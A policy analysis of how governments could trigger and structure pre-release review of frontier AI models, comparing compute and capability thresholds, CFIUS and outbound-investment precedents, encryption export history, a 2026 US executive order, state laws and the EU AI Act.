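The threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers three models from 2025 but excludes most of the Claude models released a year later. It is still useful, because it would probably have covered the two models at the centre of the June dispute. But Nesov estimates that newer training methods get about three times as much out of each operation. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, another developer using those methods could match it with about 10²⁶, and one more improvement would take the model below the threshold. A fixed threshold may therefore cover the first model with a dangerous skill but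 exclude later models that need less compute to match it. That is a serious weakness if the concern is how many people can gain access to that skill.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help for a while. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ in May 2026. A reviewer could manage about eighteen models, though the count relies on outside estimates, and similar estimates proved too high for Claude. Anthropic called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than it affects most rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

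Any fixed compute threshold will also eventually cover too many models. As computing power gets cheaper, 10²⁵ operations will become an ordinary training run for a mid-sized company, and officials will be reviewing models far behind the frontier. SB 1047 added a cost test of $100 million to prevent this, but the test would have excluded all cheaper models, including dangerous ones.

### Compute tiers in the outbound investment rules

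The US already uses compute thresholds to decide which AI investments must be reported and which are banned. Since January 2025, the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. American investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals with companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rules prohibit these deals if the system is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if it is trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

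Suppose an American fund wants to buy shares in a Chinese start-up that is building a chatbot. If training took 5 × 10²² operations, compute alone creates no duty. At 2 × 10²⁴ the fund can invest but must notify the Treasury, and at 3 × 10²⁵ it cannot invest. If the 2 × 10²⁴ model had been trained on genetic data instead of ordinary text, the fund could not invest in it either. The rules also prohibit investment in a system meant for military use or mass surveillance, however little compute went into it, and they require notice for some systems meant for uses such as cybersecurity or the control of robots.

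The investor has to work this out even though the Chinese company holds the training records. Under the rules, the investor is therefore expected to make a reasonable inquiry and is judged partly by what it should have known. Reviewing AI models would be easier, because the reviewer could put this duty on the company that ran the training.

The notification tier did not overwhelm the Treasury with filings. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule published in October, reports about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, for chips and AI together. The total is low partly because little American money was going into the covered companies, so it is weak evidence of how many filings a domestic AI regulator would receive under a similar threshold.

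The same proposal would abolish the AI tiers. It would prohibit covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Comments are due by 7 December 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* reports that the law behind the proposal calls for final regulations by about March 2027, and that the existing rules and their compute figures stay in force until then.

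A flat prohibition is easier to follow because the fund no longer has to ask how many operations a start-up used. But it treats a small translation tool like a frontier model. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) found the breadth uncharacteristic of an administration that had mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

### Measured capability

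A trigger based on what a model can do best fits the purpose of review. A law could require developers to submit any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without expert help, however they trained it. The rule would cover a small model such as o1-mini if it had this ability and exempt a huge model that lacked it.

A developer learns late whether its model must be submitted, because it cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists, and training can produce abilities that nobody planned. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that much of the value of early regulation lies in finding out which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A trigger that requires those answers to be known before the law applies would leave officials without the information they are trying to collect.

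Tests also become less useful as models improve. Developers justify some releases by showing that a model scores below a worrying level, an argument that *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes as central to the companies' own safety policies. Once models do well on every available test, a high score no longer distinguishes dangerous models from merely capable ones. The essay suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, which would keep the test hard but make the results difficult to predict and slow to check. If the benchmark is classified, as in the voluntary American framework of 2026, a developer may also not know what the threshold is until officials apply it.

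Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A loss trigger would reflect efficiency gains that a compute trigger misses, and developers could predict fairly well whether a model would reach it. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

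### Developer size, published lists and call-in

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the law apply to companies instead of models. It might cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a threshold. A finance department can tell in advance whether the company will pass it, and the company cannot take one model outside the law by changing its training technique. The approach also lets officials look at matters that no single model reveals, such as whether an employee could steal a new training method. They counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, so the reviewer would know nearly all of them by name.

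A trigger based on company size can miss a dangerous model made by a small company. Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A size trigger can also bring in every minor product of a large company, unless a second test is used to select which models to review.

Anthropic (2026) combined the two kinds of test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Its proposed duties would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Requiring both tests exempts small companies, but it also misses every model that either test alone would miss. Anthropic's chief executive defends such exemptions as a way to slow the largest developers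 while helping smaller competitors (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). That is a fair answer to the charge that regulation protects incumbents, but it doesn't answer Newsom's objection. A better combination would use company size to decide which developers must report regularly, and either compute or capability to decide which models need a full examination.

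A published list, such as the Commerce Control List or Britain's list of sensitive sectors, gives the clearest notice. Its entries can describe a type of product or name particular companies. But officials must know about a technology before they can list it. Kilcrease described the resulting gap in investment screening. CFIUS could review a Chinese venture fund's small stake in an American AI start-up as a critical-technology case only if the start-up's technology was already under export control, and much new technology was not. She proposed a list entry that would apply only to investment, so that officials could review a deal without restricting exports of the technology. An equivalent entry for AI could require a developer to submit a model without implying that the model is too dangerous to sell.

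A call-in power lets a regulator require review of models that a list leaves out, but developers are less certain in advance whether they must submit a model. The EU's AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, which brings it under the heavier duties. An earlier version of California's SB 53 was more cautious. It would have let the attorney general report that smaller developers posed a substantial risk, but covering them would have required new legislation. This would have been more democratic, but probably too slow for a model whose developer planned to publish the weights within a month.

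Call-in also works only if the reviewer hears about the model. CFIUS has staff who look for deals that nobody filed, and the 2025 outbound investment law directs the Treasury to set up a similar process. A reviewer of AI models would need similar ways to find unsubmitted models, such as reports from cloud companies or employees. If the call-in power has no stated limits, cautious developers will submit everything. They would have much less reason to do so if the reviewer could use the power only for a few named risks and only until a set deadline after release.

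### When to submit, and what reopens a review

The trigger must also specify when developers have to submit a model. Before training, officials can examine only the developer's plans for compute, data and computer security. With these, they can arrange testers and ask how the developer will protect the weights, but they can learn little about what the model will do. After training, they can test the model itself. If they wait until the week of release, they can still test it, but the developer will already have promised it to customers.

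The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about a system, including its weights and data, before deploying it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely favourable analysis from an institute concerned with extinction risk from AI, objects that the bill does not cover training or internal use, so a company could build and use a very capable system without the government knowing it existed.

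According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended only for internal use. A duty to submit models for review would not have covered this model if the duty began at public release or when a model went to partners.

Requiring clearance for every internal model would be excessive, because laboratories train many experimental versions and can switch them off. Under Anthropic's lighter framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they serve to outsiders and any internal model that is substantially riskier. But a company could train a model and build its work around it within six months, and Anthropic accepts that reports may need to be more frequent if progress speeds up. A short confidential notice when staff begin using a substantially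 riskier internal model widely would close most of this gap between reports with little extra work.

Release to partners should be a separate stage, because officials and the developer can learn things from partners' experience that laboratory tests do not show, and the developer can still withdraw access. But developers should not be able to use partner release to avoid review. With a clear rule on adding partners, both sides would have known whether Anthropic's additions to the Mythos list needed permission.

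Anthropic's framework includes a rule that would also work well for deciding when an update needs fresh review. It would require a new system card, a public document on a model's abilities and tests, when a developer puts on general release a model that is materially more capable, in a listed category of risk, than anything it has deployed before. It would also require one when a developer releases a model under materially weaker safeguards than it used for an earlier model of similar or greater ability. If the same rule triggered review, Anthropic could have tightened Fable 5's filters in June without filing again, but it would have had to file before loosening them.

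A developer could avoid this rule by releasing ten small improvements, none of which is a material change on its own. Officials can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one they reviewed, instead of the last one the developer released. The comparison should also cover the whole product. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and from the computing time it gets, so a developer can make a system more capable without changing the model's weights. Giving a cleared model control of a web browser, or letting it work for a day instead of an hour, may matter more than another round of training.

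The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets its signatories skip outside evaluation when a new model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough. To save effort on minor versions, a reviewer could accept short statements of equivalence on the same basis and check a sample of them.

### How review systems outgrow their purpose

Whatever trigger a legislature picks, officials will probably want to widen it later. Scope creep is the growth of a review system beyond the risks it was set up to address, and the usual example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). President Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, with no power to stop a deal. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu had tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild, Congress gave the President power to block foreign takeovers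 that threatened national security. After an uproar over a Dubai company's plan to run terminals at American ports, a 2007 law established the committee in statute and directed its attention to critical infrastructure and buyers controlled by foreign governments.

The 2018 law expanded CFIUS's coverage the most. CFIUS had previously reviewed deals that gave a foreigner control of a company, which left out most venture capital. Congress added smaller stakes that give the investor certain rights, but only in three kinds of business, including those that hold sensitive personal data. It also added some land deals, mainly because of worries about foreigners settling next to military bases. The Defense Department took the lead in deciding which land counted, and the committee can extend that coverage by regulation.

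Not all of this was creep. Each law answered a gap that Congress had debated in public, and Kilcrease considered the 2018 changes productive. She objects to the growth that happened in practice. CFIUS is supposed to act only where other laws are inadequate, but the United States has no general law on data privacy, so the committee became the first line of defence for personal data. It protected data only at companies with a foreign investor, while their competitors could sell similar data abroad. In January 2018, months before Congress wrote personal data into the statute, the Chinese company Ant Financial abandoned its purchase of the money-transfer firm MoneyGram because it could not get the committee's approval. An AI reviewer would face the same pressure to expand. If it is the only body that sees models before release, people will ask it to deal with copyright, bias and children's safety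 too.

The outbound investment programme has grown faster. It began with a 2023 executive order covering China and three areas of technology. The 2025 law added countries such as Russia and Iran, along with hypersonic systems and supercomputing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the law also authorised the Treasury to define further technologies that "enable military, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities". The October 2026 proposal added biotechnology, which Congress had not listed, and according to WilmerHale the category extends to medicines and biofuels. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report some limits, including a floor of $50,000 and exclusions for many financial investments such as stock purchases. These limits reduce the number of small cases but do little to narrow the range of technologies covered.

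Britain's problem has been too many harmless filings. Its 2021 Act requires notification in 17 sectors, including AI. Buyers who are unsure whether they must notify do so to avoid the penalties for wrongly failing to, and officials clear about nineteen in twenty notified deals without calling them in. Even a company moving a subsidiary within its own group could have to notify. In July 2025 the government consulted on redrawing the sector definitions, including the one for AI, and it has also planned to exempt some internal reorganisations. But the consultation also proposed adding water companies and giving semiconductors and critical minerals their own entries, so regular review makes a list more accurate without necessarily making it shorter.

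The most instructive failure for AI is the attempt to control exports of hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to control products used to create or operate "intrusion software". Its members were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. But security researchers use much the same code and techniques to find flaws and report them to people who can fix them. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed an American version in 2015, companies and researchers protested that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

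BIS held back its rule, and the United States renegotiated the control with the other members. In 2017 they agreed to exempt technology shared for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. BIS did not publish its revised rule until 2021, when it added an exception for many legitimate cybersecurity exports. Fixing the badly drafted definition had taken eight years. The drafters had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Legislators writing a capability trigger for AI could easily make the same mistake, because a law covering any model that finds software flaws would include the models defenders most want.

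China shows how a filing requirement can become a power to refuse approval. Rules that took effect in 2022 required certain internet platforms to register their recommendation algorithms with the state within ten working days of starting the service. In 2023 the government also required security assessments and filing for generative AI services offered to the public. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that regulators then turned registration into licensing when they began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values".

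Loesel, an analyst at an American think tank, was arguing against review before release in the United States, and the comparison with China has limits. The Chinese government wanted control over the output of AI services from the start, and said so in its 2023 rules. But regardless of a government's ideology, a company that cannot launch until an official accepts its filing needs that official's permission, whatever the law calls it. A legislature that wants only notification should provide that a filing takes effect on receipt and that officials can return it only if specified items are missing.

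Some limits and exemptions have lasted. The 2018 law restricted CFIUS's new power over small stakes to three kinds of business, and that limit held so firmly that Kilcrease wanted a narrow exception for emerging technology. Passive investors remain outside the new power, and qualified investors from a few close allies can skip review of small stakes and land purchases, but not of takeovers. An exemption can also go too far, as in the voluntary American framework, which leaves out open models even though nobody can reverse their release.

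Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless officials renew it, have a weaker record. BIS's control list has a temporary category for new technologies, where entries normally lapse after a year. In January 2020 BIS used it for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images, and a year later it renewed the entry. The deadline at least forced officials to decide whether to keep the control.

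General statements of purpose have restrained officials least. CFIUS took on data protection despite its status as a last resort, and officials have stretched the phrase "national security" to cover whatever worried the government of the day. Anthropic's framework lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the others worse. Under the framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers are covered. Anthropic also expects the list of risks to change. A legislature should let the agency make technical corrections after public comment, such as moving a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, but should require a new law to add political persuasion or copyright to the list, because that would give the reviewer a new job.

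## Requiring notice without the power to refuse

Under notification, a developer has to submit a model before releasing it. Officials can read the submission, ask questions and prepare for the release, but they cannot forbid it.

The most obvious benefit of required notice is that the company that trained a model must tell officials that it exists, what it can do and when customers will get it. Outsiders' guesses are a poor substitute, as the fourfold error in estimating Claude's training compute showed.

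Notice also gives other people time to prepare. Suppose a developer tells the government in March that its April release can break into a widely used email server. The server's maker can write a patch, and hospitals and banks can install it before attackers get the model. A month is useful because a patch may take only days to write, though many organisations are slow to install one. It would be much less useful if the model could help someone make a new pathogen, because vaccines take far longer.

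A filing leaves a dated record of what the developer knew. If the model later causes harm, a court can compare the filing with what the company told its customers. The record also gives the developer a reason to fix problems without being ordered to, because a company that releases a model a week after officials warned it in writing about a flaw will have trouble defending the release to a jury.

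All of this depends on a filing that arrives early enough, staff who can understand it, and a penalty for staying silent or lying.

### Short declarations to CFIUS

CFIUS must respond within 30 days to declarations, which are short filings. It counted 140 of them in its annual report for 2025, including 51 that were mandatory. It cleared about two-thirds and asked for a full notice in about a quarter.

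| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Full notice requested | No conclusion reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 94 | 35 (37%) | 26 (28%) | 32 (34%) |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 (64%) | 28 (22%) | 16 (13%) |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 (73%) | 30 (18%) | 12 (7%) |
| 2022 | 154 | 90 (58%) | 50 (32%) | 14 (9%) |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 (76%) | 20 (18%) | 6 (6%) |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 (78%) | 17 (15%) | 7 (6%) |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 (66%) | 36 (26%) | 11 (8%) |

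The few remaining declarations ended in withdrawal or rejection. The 2019 figures are not fully comparable because only a limited range of deals could use the short form before 2020. The jump in requests for a full notice in 2025 could reflect riskier deals, more cautious officials or the staff shortages that the committee reported that year.

A short form can evidently resolve most harmless cases. But a third of the parties in 2025 waited about a month without getting clearance, and some then had to start again with the longer form. A developer in that position would have done better to file the longer form first, so a reviewer of AI models should publish examples of releases that suit each form.

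CFIUS never opened a review on its own initiative after any of the 925 declarations it handled from 2018 to 2025. One likely reason is that a request to the parties was usually enough, because the committee's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. A declaration therefore looks like a notification, but the deal can still be blocked. This makes the figures better evidence of how well short filings sort cases than of what notice could achieve alone.

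### How encryption moved from a licence to a notice

Export law contains purer examples of notice, and the most instructive, the rule for encryption, began as a strict licensing requirement. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the US government classed it as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency responsible for breaking foreign codes.

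By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed encryption too. From 1992, the State Department quickly approved mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key protecting a Netscape browser session in about eight days, using computers at several research institutes.

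American companies responded by making weaker products for foreigners. Netscape offered 128-bit encryption at home and 40-bit encryption abroad. Under a compromise with the government, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the export version of its Notes software but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only the other 40. Some of this weak encryption remained in software many years after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use "export-grade" keys.

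Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it told him he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government may not require a licence to publish it. A federal judge in California ruled in his favour the following year.

President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996. For two years, under a form of conditional clearance, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil liberties group supporting Bernstein, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours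 with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held by two votes to one that the Commerce rules were also unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so a licensing scheme for publishing it needed the safeguards that courts demand of censors. The Commerce scheme lacked them because officials could refuse a licence on open-ended grounds of national security or foreign policy, cases referred to the President had no firm deadline, and applicants had no meaningful access to a court. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a means of controlling a machine.

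The White House announced looser rules on 16 September 1999, and two weeks later the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Commerce issued its new rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the constitutional question. Bernstein's suit was only one source of pressure to loosen the rules. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, American software makers feared losing customers to them, and bills to relax the controls had wide support in Congress.

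Under the 2000 rules, a company with a commercial product submitted it for a single technical review and could generally start exporting after 30 days, regardless of the length of its encryption keys. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and embargoed countries remained off limits. A programmer who published source code freely had only to send the government a copy or a web address by the time of publication, and did not have to wait for an answer.

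BIS has since reduced even these duties. In 2010 it let companies classify most ordinary products themselves and report them once a year. In 2021 it dropped the email requirement for published source code that uses standard encryption methods. It still requires a classification request and a 30-day wait for more sensitive items, such as some network equipment and code-breaking tools. BIS was right to drop the email, because a notice that officials rarely act on is hard to justify. But the history suggests that a notification system will become a formality unless people use the filings.

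The encryption precedent fits some AI models better than others. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and by 2000 the government had little hope of keeping it from foreigners. An official who believes a model could help build a biological weapon has much less reason to settle for notice. A court might also give model weights less protection than source code, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

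A newer BIS exception, Notified Advanced Computing, is stricter than its name suggests. BIS created it in October 2023 for some less powerful AI chips and for certain chips not meant for data centres, such as those in gaming computers. An exporter shipping them to China or another country under a US arms embargo must notify BIS at least 25 days in advance. BIS then decides whether the shipment can go ahead under the exception or needs a licence. The exception therefore works as a call-in power with a short standstill, since officials can move any shipment they object to into the licensing system. The contrast with the encryption email shows why drafters should consider what happens if officials object, and not only whether a rule uses the word "notify".

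### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

American officials were testing frontier models by agreement well before the June dispute over Fable 5. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered models to CAISI for testing since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House pressed Meta to join them in June.

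Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, built a larger voluntary system around such tests. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

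An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. But the 30 days end when partners get the model, so defenders may have more than 30 days before the public gets it. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use that time to look for software flaws together and decide which patches to distribute first. The clearinghouse is the best feature of the scheme, because early notice does little good if the people who must fix the flaws never hear of them.

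Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

People briefed at the White House described parts of the framework for Axios' *Scoop*. It covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. It restricts employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several offices take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes the test results more relevant to what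 customers will get but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the procedure. A published hacking test could help developers train to it and might show attackers what to look for. But a company can learn who decides, what it must submit and what happens after 30 days without seeing any test questions. Secrecy also weakens the record that notice is supposed to create. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

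The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target.

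The scheme also affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested leading models before release since 2023 with the developers' consent. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

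The American request had a real security purpose, since a model could leak from any additional tester. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and British testers may notice flaws that American testers miss. Testing in parallel would have given both countries more time. The administration has become more willing to demand information after a model's release. According to The Straits Times, the President's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

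### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes disclosure compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

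Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. But no state official can use the law to refuse a release, and the developer may publish its report on the model the same day the model comes out. The law therefore gives California information and a record but does not guarantee defenders any time to prepare before a release.

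*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Compulsory disclosure produces the evidence that later rules will need. That is a good reason to begin with notice, provided that somebody checks the disclosures, because a developer that tests its model badly can sincerely report that the model is safe.

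New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text closer to California's. California's legislators had also settled for disclosure, passing SB 53 after a stronger bill, SB 1047, was vetoed.

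### The EU's notice, with a power held in reserve

The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, usually 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate their training compute before a large training run, so the Commission can learn of a model months before its release. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used, but the heavier duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

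This first notice contains little information about what the model can do, because the developer may not have trained it yet. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers much of what is missing. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's abilities, risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, though in some circumstances the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still show that it meets its duties under the Act.

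These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requiring any of these steps, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding.

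In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended mainly to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal left the notification duty for powerful models and the August 2026 start of enforcement unchanged.

A developer in Europe can therefore release a model without waiting for approval, but it may have to withdraw the model later. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because officials do not delay every release and can still act on what they learn afterwards. The power to require withdrawal is much weaker for published weights, which nobody can recall.

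Each of these systems lacks something another has. California requires a description of the finished model but no advance notice. The EU requires early notice, but most of the detail comes later. The US federal scheme provides both early notice and detail, along with direct access to the model, but only for closed models whose developers volunteer.

### Toothless, or a veto in disguise

Notice has critics on opposite sides, and some consider it too weak. *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026) reports that Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards, responded to the June order by urging Congress to make participation mandatory and to extend the reviews beyond cyber threats. Compulsory filing would cover developers who choose not to participate, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that officials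 had found could disable hospital equipment. Under a pure notification law, officials could warn the hospitals but could not act against the developer.

Others think the American scheme is already a veto. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval system labelled voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Its evidence is that Commerce's letter to Anthropic came ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, and that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

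Just Security observed that the order invokes no statute that could support a permit system, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one. The legal point is sound, but it gives developers little protection because officials used export law instead of the order, and no court ruled on whether they could.

In May, before these events, the James Madison Institute argued that the government did not need coercive power because the leading developers were already giving CAISI their models to test. The developers' record since 2024 partly supports this. Companies have good reasons to accept free expert testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so for well over a year before the export letter. But Anthropic's cooperation before the launch of Fable 5 did not protect it, and another developer could conclude that sharing a model gives officials more material for an order against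 it.

The American scheme works partly as a veto, as its critics say, because the officials who receive the voluntary submissions can also use a separate power that has no published criteria, and developers cannot tell when they will use it. Requiring notice does not by itself create a veto. Programmers who published encryption code sent notice by email for two decades without facing a hidden licensing system, even though BIS kept licensing powers over other encryption products. The rule was public, treated everyone alike, and required only the email. CFIUS can block a declared transaction, but it is also fair to those who file because it is open about that power and gives a safe harbour to the companies it clears.

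A legislature that wants to keep a notice requirement from turning into an approval requirement could copy both features. The law could make filings take effect on receipt. It could also bar officials from later restricting a model because of an ability that the developer had fully disclosed and they had not questioned within the notice period, unless new evidence emerged. Developers would then have a reason to disclose more, and officials would have to read the filings promptly. But an overworked reviewer who missed a danger in a filing would find it harder to correct the mistake.

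That bargain is acceptable for a hosted model, because new evidence can still lead to its withdrawal, but it is harder to accept for open models. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model with Mythos-level hacking skills, the days before release are the only time to prepare, and the American framework has no provision for notice of such a release. Including open models would place little burden on their developers, since they could still publish on the planned date. But if officials concluded during those days that no patch would be ready in time, a notification law would give them no power to stop the release.

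## Clearing a release on conditions

Conditional clearance gives officials an option between allowing a release and blocking it. If a model can break into email servers and no patch is ready, officials can let the developer give the model to the companies that run those servers and withhold it from everyone else until the patch is out. This depends on officials being able to detect when a developer breaks the terms, a problem CFIUS has worked on for more than two decades.

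### How CFIUS makes and polices an agreement

In the earlier example, a foreign manufacturer wants to buy an American maker of radar components. CFIUS bases the terms on its analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Officials can seldom change the threat, because they have no power over the buyer's loyalties, so most terms reduce the vulnerability by limiting what the buyer can reach. If officials fear that the buyer's engineers will copy a design, they can require the American company to keep the design on a separate network and get approval for foreign visitors. If they fear that the buyer will close a production line the Navy depends on, they can ask it to guarantee supply for a set number of years.

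CFIUS and the companies then negotiate, and they often need more time than the case allows. When they do, the companies usually withdraw their notice and file it again. CFIUS let companies withdraw 61 of the notices filed in 2025, mostly so that they could consider its terms, and the companies refiled 51. In seven cases the companies abandoned the deal, either because CFIUS could find no terms that would remove the risk or because they refused the terms it offered.

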